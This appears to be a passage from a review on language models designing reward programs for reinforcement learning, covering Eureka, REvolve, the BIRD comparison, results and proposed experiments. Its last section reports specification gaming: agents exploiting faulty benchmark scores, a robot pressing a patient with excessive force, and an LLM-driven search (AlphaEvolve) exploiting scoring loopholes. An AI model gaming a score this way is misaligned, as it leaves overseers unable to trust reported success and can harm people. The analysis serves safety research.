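The gap matters less for reward design than for biology. The optimal reward problem takes the agent as given, so an engineer can solve it without a theory of what makes something an agent. But if agency does originate in the struggle to maintain a body, a limited supply of energy helps give an animal its goals as well as making them harder to pursue.

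## Reward programs evolved by language models, since 2023

In 2010, Niekum evolved reward programs using random mutations that took no account of the task. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and code, can read a description of the task and propose a reward to match. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) used this ability of OpenAI's GPT-4 to search for rewards. They adopted the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues and allowed candidates to be any program that can read the simulator's variables.

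### How Eureka searches

Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short description of a task, such as making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible, and the part of the simulator's code that lists what the robot observes, with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs, and each was used to train a new neural network with the algorithm PPO. They then ranked the trained agents by a separate task score, such as the robot's forward progress. GPT-4 received the best program with a summary of its training and wrote 16 revisions. Each search had five rounds, and they ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 trained agents per task.

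The task score is the fitness, the program is the agent's reward, and the reward search consists of rounds of writing programs and training agents with them. The agent learns with PPO, using fixed settings and a fixed amount of training.

The summary records how each reward component and the task score changed during training. The score alone would show that a reward had failed, but not why. If one component hardly changes, for instance, the learner is failing to improve it, and the instructions to GPT-4 suggest rescaling, rewriting or dropping it.

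One published example is a reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. As printed, the first draft adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which rewards the hand for keeping its fingers away. A revision replaces the distance with exp(−10 × distance), which is highest when a finger touches the object. Another change subtracts a penalty of exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) for spinning faster than 0.5. The penalty is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 but practically zero at 2.5, so fast spinning is barely penalized. Code like this can look sensible and do the opposite of what its labels suggest, which is a good reason to judge it by the agents it trains.

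### Eureka against expert rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. Nine were tasks such as running or balancing a ball, and the other 20 required two robot hands to do things such as open scissors or stack blocks. They compared Eureka's rewards with the task score itself used as a reward, with rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, and with rewards from L2R, an earlier method in which a language model fills in reward templates.

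For the nine varied tasks they calculated

normalised score = (Eureka − objective) / |expert − objective|,

where each term is the task score of an agent trained on that reward. This resembles the share of the performance gap in the bird experiments, but with an expert's reward in place of an unbounded agent. A value of 1 means that Eureka's reward helped as much as the expert's. It doesn't show how far either agent was from the best possible behaviour.

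Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine varied tasks and 15 of the 20 hand tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83 per cent. The abstract gives the same percentage for tasks on which Eureka "outperforms" experts, so that figure seems to include ties. The average improvement was 52 per cent, after Ma and colleagues capped each task's normalised score at 3 to limit the effect of a few extreme values. L2R performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but much worse on complex ones.

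The comparison with the expert rewards is fairly strict. Ma and colleagues retrained each final reward five times, which removes most of the luck in picking the best of 400 candidates, and they used PPO settings that other people had tuned for the expert rewards. The comparison with the objective reward is weaker because nobody had tuned the settings for it.

Removing the component values from the training summary lowered the average normalised score on the nine varied tasks by 28.6 per cent. Revision also helped more than extra sampling, since two rounds of 16 programs did better than 32 first drafts. Eureka performed worse with GPT-3.5, a weaker model, but still reached the expert level on most of the varied tasks. When the search started from an expert's reward, it improved on both that reward and Eureka's usual result. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities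 matter but are worse at turning them into a reward.

Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so five searches used fewer than 960 processor-hours per task. The agent with the objective reward trained only as long as a single final agent, so the results are evidence of mitigation but not of strong mitigation.

### Larger populations and equal budgets

Eureka passes on only the best program from each round, so an early success can keep the search from finding better ideas. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps a population of programs on 13 "islands" that evolve mostly separately. GPT-4 creates new programs by changing one component of a program or combining components of two. A new program stays if its fitness is at least the average on its island. A search covers seven generations of 16 programs.

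Hazra and colleagues also replaced the task score with human judgement. Raters watch pairs of short videos and choose the better behaviour, and the Elo system, which ranks chess players, turns their choices into fitness. If program A has rating σ_A and B has σ_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400)),

and A's rating then changes by 32 × (result − E_A), where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Ten raters judged 20 pairs each per generation, or 1,400 pairs in a full search. They also ticked boxes for what they liked and disliked, and GPT-4 received these comments.

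The three tasks were driving a car through a simulated neighbourhood, making a humanoid robot run and opening a door with a robot hand. Hazra and colleagues ran each kind of search with each kind of fitness, and a new group of raters compared the final agents.

| Search and fitness | Driving | Humanoid | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human judgement | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, formula | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
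| Eureka, human judgement | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, formula | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert reward, no search | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

A human driver was rated 1586 on the driving task. Measuring fitness by human judgement instead of the formula raised the rating by 46 to 123 points, and using REvolve's search instead of Eureka's raised it by 29 to 118, so the measure of fitness mattered about as much as the search method. The agents selected by people also scored higher on the formulas, so they weren't just pleasing raters. But these results come from only two random seeds. One generation of the driving task used 16 graphics processors for about 50 hours, and a full search takes 5,600 processor-hours.

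Many variants of Eureka followed. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the candidate reward programs as a search tree, and *R^2E* (2026) gives the language model several specialised roles. Their results are hard to compare, partly because the baselines called "Eureka" can differ greatly in how much they search. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), the Eureka-style baseline uses a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, but tries only four programs, while a single search in the original Eureka tried 80.

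Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic rebuilt 14 methods in one framework, called BIRD. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of them, using the same amount of agent training for each. REvolve, which used the benchmark's score as its fitness measure in this comparison, performed best in three of four families of robot tasks. The other methods were hard to tell apart. Extra rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because most programs were weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

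The BIRD team then tested 30 design choices one at a time, and only four clearly helped: summarising the feedback, showing the language model its last four attempts, using task success as the fitness, and keeping the version of the agent that earned the most of its own reward during training. After trying 24 combinations of simple choices on four tasks, the team arrived at a recipe whose supervised version, ERA-S, outranked REvolve over all 21 tasks. ERA-S still ranked higher when the team excluded the tasks used for development.

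Keeping the best version of an agent changes the training procedure, though, and could help an agent with any reward. Some of the improvement in these systems therefore comes from better training rather than better rewards.

### Does the best reward depend on the learner?

Ma and colleagues cite Booth and colleagues' finding that a reward's success depends on the learner as a reason for including training details in the summary. But Eureka's main experiments and the main comparisons in REvolve and BIRD used a single learner for each task. REvolve used a form of Q-learning for driving and a method related to policy gradients for the other tasks, so its results don't separate the effect of the learner from that of the task.

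The closest evidence comes from a study that kept the learner fixed and made the task harder. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents in small grid worlds, including DoorKey, the key-and-door task that Forbes and colleagues had used. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards, and every final agent trained for 3,000 episodes.

In a five-by-five DoorKey grid, agents with only the objective reward succeeded in 99.8 per cent of episodes. The success rate was 85.3 per cent with rewards written in one attempt and 99.7 per cent with rewards revised after short test runs. In an eight-by-eight grid, revised rewards raised the same learner's success rate from 2.3 per cent with the objective reward alone to 97.6 per cent. As with planning depth in the bird experiments, the new reward helped only where the learner usually failed without it.

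This isn't a general rule. In another grid, where the agent has to avoid lava, it succeeded 64.4 per cent of the time with the objective reward and 54.4 per cent with the revised rewards, although there was plenty of room for improvement. Larger and smaller grids also differ in more than the amount of training they need, so these results can't replace a test with several learners on one task.

The rewards varied widely in quality. In the larger DoorKey grid, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between rewards. The maximum possible is about 50, so most rewards must have worked either very well or hardly at all. Retraining with the same reward changed the result by only 0.3 points. If half of all drafts worked, four independent drafts would all fail only one time in 16, which may be why writing four rewards and keeping the best was competitive with the more elaborate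 method of diagnosing and repairing one.

Revision used up to 1,500 additional training episodes, 1.5 times as many as the agent with the objective reward received. Wang and colleagues report controls indicating that the extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. Much of the benefit came from describing common mistakes to the language model in advance, such as a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly.

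Eureka's pen-spinning experiment shows that a good reward may not be enough for a learner with limited training, and that the order of training tasks can also matter. A simulated hand trained from scratch with Eureka's reward couldn't complete a single cycle of a fixed spinning pattern. When the hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations and then trained on the pattern with the same reward, it completed many cycles in a row.

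A designer can also change the agent's observations or learning rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Eureka and similar methods assume the observations the agent is given are sufficient. Its method searches for observations and rewards together. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) applies REvolve's evolutionary scheme to the learning rule and leaves the reward unchanged. Both approaches are alternatives to compensating for a weak agent through its reward, but neither shows how the best reward changes with the agent.

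*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) is outside the language-model literature, but its general framework comes closer to this question. The framework takes the learning algorithm as one of its inputs, and a teacher redesigns the reward in every round as the learner's policy changes.

On the hand tasks, Eureka's rewards led to faster learning on average than the plain task score or the expert rewards. This suggests that they partly make up for short training, so their gain over the task score may shrink as training grows. But Ma and colleagues selected each reward for its result at the end of a fixed training period. As in Fish-or-Bait, a different reward could be best if training lasted only a quarter as long.

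A direct test would take about ten tasks and vary one limit of the learner at a time:

- training of 1, 4, 16 and 64 million steps;
- a small and a large network;
- a policy with memory and one without.

The experimenters would run a separate reward search for each learner, and tune the learner's settings as carefully for the objective reward as for the new one. They would then train every learner on every selected reward, with new random seeds. If rewards are specific to learners, each learner should do best with the reward found for it. If the rewards mainly make up for short training, their lead over the objective reward should narrow as training gets longer. A lead that persisted at 64 million steps would suggest another cause, such as the rewards containing knowledge about the task that the score doesn't.

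A test of strong mitigation should give the agent with the objective reward as much training as the entire search used. For 40 candidates trained for 4 million steps each, that is 160 million steps. This is practical for small simulated robots, but probably not for REvolve's driving task.

### When the task score is wrong

An agent can exploit a badly written reward, but the outer search will discard that reward if the task score is low. The search has no safeguard against mistakes in the task score itself, so it keeps refining a reward that scores highly even if the resulting behaviour is useless or harmful.

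The BIRD team found such behaviour when two members watched videos of the trained agents. In the walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, nine of 67 agents scored above 75 per cent on the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and many flailed wildly. To check whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the team wrote two simple controllers by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place. These scored about as well, so the fault was in the benchmark's reward. In an assistive task, a robot scored well while scratching a patient's arm, though at one point it pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

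REvolve's driving formula mostly measures speed and position on the road, so apparently a car can score well for a while and lose little when it crashes. In a new setting with heavier traffic, agents trained on REvolve's best reward lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps, yet scored 0.68, compared with 0.75 for a human driver who completed every run.

The search process can find faults in the scoring that nobody would think of. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps those that score well, though its users usually want mathematical results, not rewards. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one user reports that it made a new kind of list and "updated the meaning of length". AlphaEvolve's developers added a critique step that looks for common loopholes before a search begins. This step caught many, but new ones still appeared during searches.

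Hazra and colleagues go further, arguing that anyone able to write a good fitness formula could probably write a good reward just as easily, so a search that needs a formula solves little. This is convincing for driving, where good behaviour is hard to express as a formula, but wrong for DoorKey. There, "the agent reached the goal" is a good measure of success but a nearly useless reward for a PPO learner in the larger grid. The optimal reward problem is worth solving only because recognising success can be much easier than guiding a limited learner towards it.

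Human judgement helps where people can see what matters. Ma and colleagues had a person comment on a humanoid's running style in place of the automatic summary. The resulting agent ran somewhat slower than the one selected by speed, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it. In BIRD, human ratings of whether a task was complete had a correlation of 0.78 with the score for simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 for assistive tasks, partly because contact force doesn't show on video. Human raters in a REvolve search could therefore have approved the robot that pressed too hard.

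Automatic judges have the same difficulty. Some methods in BIRD replace the task score with a vision-language model, which rates the agent's success from images. One such judge scored clips in which the camera didn't show the outcome, and the team noticed only when people checked the clips. They recommend giving the judge measurements such as speed as well as images. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system that derives its own performance measures from a written description of the task. This saves the designer from writing a formula, but the search depends on whether the language model interprets the description correctly.

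The scratching robot's poor score on a second measure, the benchmark's formula for the patient's preferences, revealed the problem. A designer could keep such a measure out of the search and use it only to check the final agent. A designer could also treat force as a constraint, as Uchibe and Doya did with battery capture, so that no amount of successful scratching can make up for hurting the patient.
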